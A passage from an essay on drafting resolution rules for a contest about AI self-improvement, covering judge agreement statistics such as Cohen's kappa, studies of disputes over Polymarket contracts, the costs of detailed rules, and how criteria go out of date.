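They agree on 16 cases, or 80 per cent. But two people who each said YES half the time at random would agree on about half the cases. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

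The judges' kappa is 0.6, which means they achieved 60 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 would mean that they always agree, and 0 that they do no better than chance. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study in which two people scored advice from AI models, set a target of at least 0.70. The contest's judges would have reached that by agreeing on 17 of the 20 cases. With so few cases, though, the 95 per cent interval for their kappa is wide, from about 0.25 to 0.95.

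The mix of test cases also matters. The two annotators in the study of ambiguous questions agreed on 393 of 400 individual questions, but they both called nearly all of them clear. Kappa is only about 0.45 for their answers, because they would have agreed on almost 97 per cent by chance. Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement, is 0.98 for the same answers. A test with 19 easy NO cases would be a poor guide to how the judges will handle a real candidate.

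The disagreements are more useful than the score, so each judge should note which clause decided each case. If two of the four disagreements were about what counts as a technical decision, clause 1 needs examples. If a third was about a blog post that described the run but hardly mentioned the new model, clause 4 should say how much detail a description needs. If the fourth arose because a judge overlooked a line, it requires no change to the text.

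After revising the draft, the organiser should test it on new cases, since the judges will remember the old ones. *PHMForge* (2026), a benchmark for industrial AI agents, used a similar procedure. Two experts rated 30 test scenarios and disagreed substantially on seven. After discussion, the team revised six of these and replaced the seventh with a new scenario, which went through the same review.

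No wording of a rule will remove every disagreement. Bosse and colleagues had three AI agents resolve 1,499 questions. Two of the agents were copies with identical instructions, yet they disagreed on 70 questions. Each copy disagreed with the third agent, which had a different prompt, on about 100.

Vague criteria seem to do much worse. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), experienced forecasters rated the quality of other people's explanations. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high or low, pairs of raters agreed 68.6 per cent of the time on average, but the average kappa was only 0.12. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two AI models judged answers on four criteria and agreed most on the most concrete and least on the most holistic. Four criteria are too few to establish that concreteness was the reason.

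A rule can produce high agreement between judges and still be bad, because two judges may both accept a run that the organiser never meant to count. The organiser should therefore write down the intended answers beforehand and compare them with the judges' rulings.

### Whether clearer rules reduce disputes

The best evidence comes from *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026), a study of 802,863 Polymarket contracts. Dispute records exist for about two-thirds of them, and traders disputed 0.31 per cent of those. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of a dispute were roughly five times as high for contracts without an identifiable source as for those that used an automatic data feed. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23 per cent higher odds, so a text three grades harder would have nearly twice the odds.

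Contracts with a clause for edge cases, such as postponement or a missing source, were more prone to disputes, perhaps because their creators expected trouble. But among contracts with such clauses, those that covered more possibilities had fewer disputes. These are associations, so they don't prove that adding a source or a clause to a given contract would prevent a dispute.

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, are more doubtful that wording causes disputes. They showed AI models the rules of 549 disputed Polymarket events and 549 undisputed ones and asked which would end in dispute. The best model was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 for guessing. They conclude that disputes come mainly from outside events, such as conflicting reports or slow official confirmation. Another possible explanation is that the AI models missed real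 flaws in the text. Mahrous' statistical model ranked contracts by risk of dispute much better than chance, although it couldn't reliably pick out individual disputes either.

Both studies count disputes, which are an imperfect sign of bad rulings. Traders may not bother to challenge a wrong ruling on a small market, and may challenge a correct one because they lost money. Most Polymarket contracts also concern subjects such as sport and cryptocurrency prices, where the outcome is usually clear. Neither study tested blind judging, sister questions, clarification logs, named substitutes or appeals. There is no direct evidence that these clauses reduce disputes, so the case for using them in an AI contest rests on the failures they are meant to prevent.

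### What the rule costs

The full rule takes so much work that it makes sense only for a handful of important questions. It needs five judges and substitutes, an appeals panel, a clerk and an independent evaluator. The 20-case trial alone would take two judges nearly nine hours in total at 13 minutes a case, the average time Bosse and colleagues' expert needed for simpler questions. The control model could cost a developer far more than the prize is worth. If developers refuse to train one, the contest will end in the default even if an AI could have met the milestone.

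A longer rule is also harder to read, and Mahrous' results suggest that disputes are more common both when the text is difficult and when it omits edge cases. Metaculus advises putting complicated details in the fine print, which keeps the main text short, but some entrants won't read the fine print.

Detailed rules can also miss their purpose. *Systematizing Epistemics* compares them with American accounting standards, which are meant to list every trick and need constant updates, while international standards rely more on general principles. The same author points out that a question about whether the US Senate will pass a particular gun bill resolves NO if Congress passes the same measure as part of another bill. Asking about "a bill such as" that one would fix this but leave more to argue about.

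Developers can aim for a published threshold. A company could train its system on problems like those in the secret test, or stage one expensive run for publicity while people continue to do its ordinary research. Clause 1 is more worrying because it gives developers a reason to keep people out of technical decisions. The exception for safety pauses helps, but an engineer who changed a risky setting without stopping the run would still disqualify the attempt. Metaculus' guidelines warn against questions that encourage harmful acts. A $10,000 prize is unlikely to influence a large laboratory, but a market worth hundreds of millions might.

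Criteria also become outdated. Kurzweil and Kapor's rules require human judges whose intelligence has not been "enhanced" by machine intelligence, for example through the use of an external computer. In 2002 this requirement probably seemed a sensible way to exclude people with brain implants. By 2029, a strict reader could use it to disqualify anyone who regularly works with a chatbot. The two men can amend their rules if they find them inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or contrary to Turing's intent, and their committee can do so if either man is unavailable.

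Clause 1 could become outdated in a similar way, because it is written for an AI that improves by training a new model. If future systems instead improve by continually updating themselves as they work, there may be no separate successor to test. The judges would then have to rule NO on a system that most people would call self-improving, and the sister contests would have the same fault.
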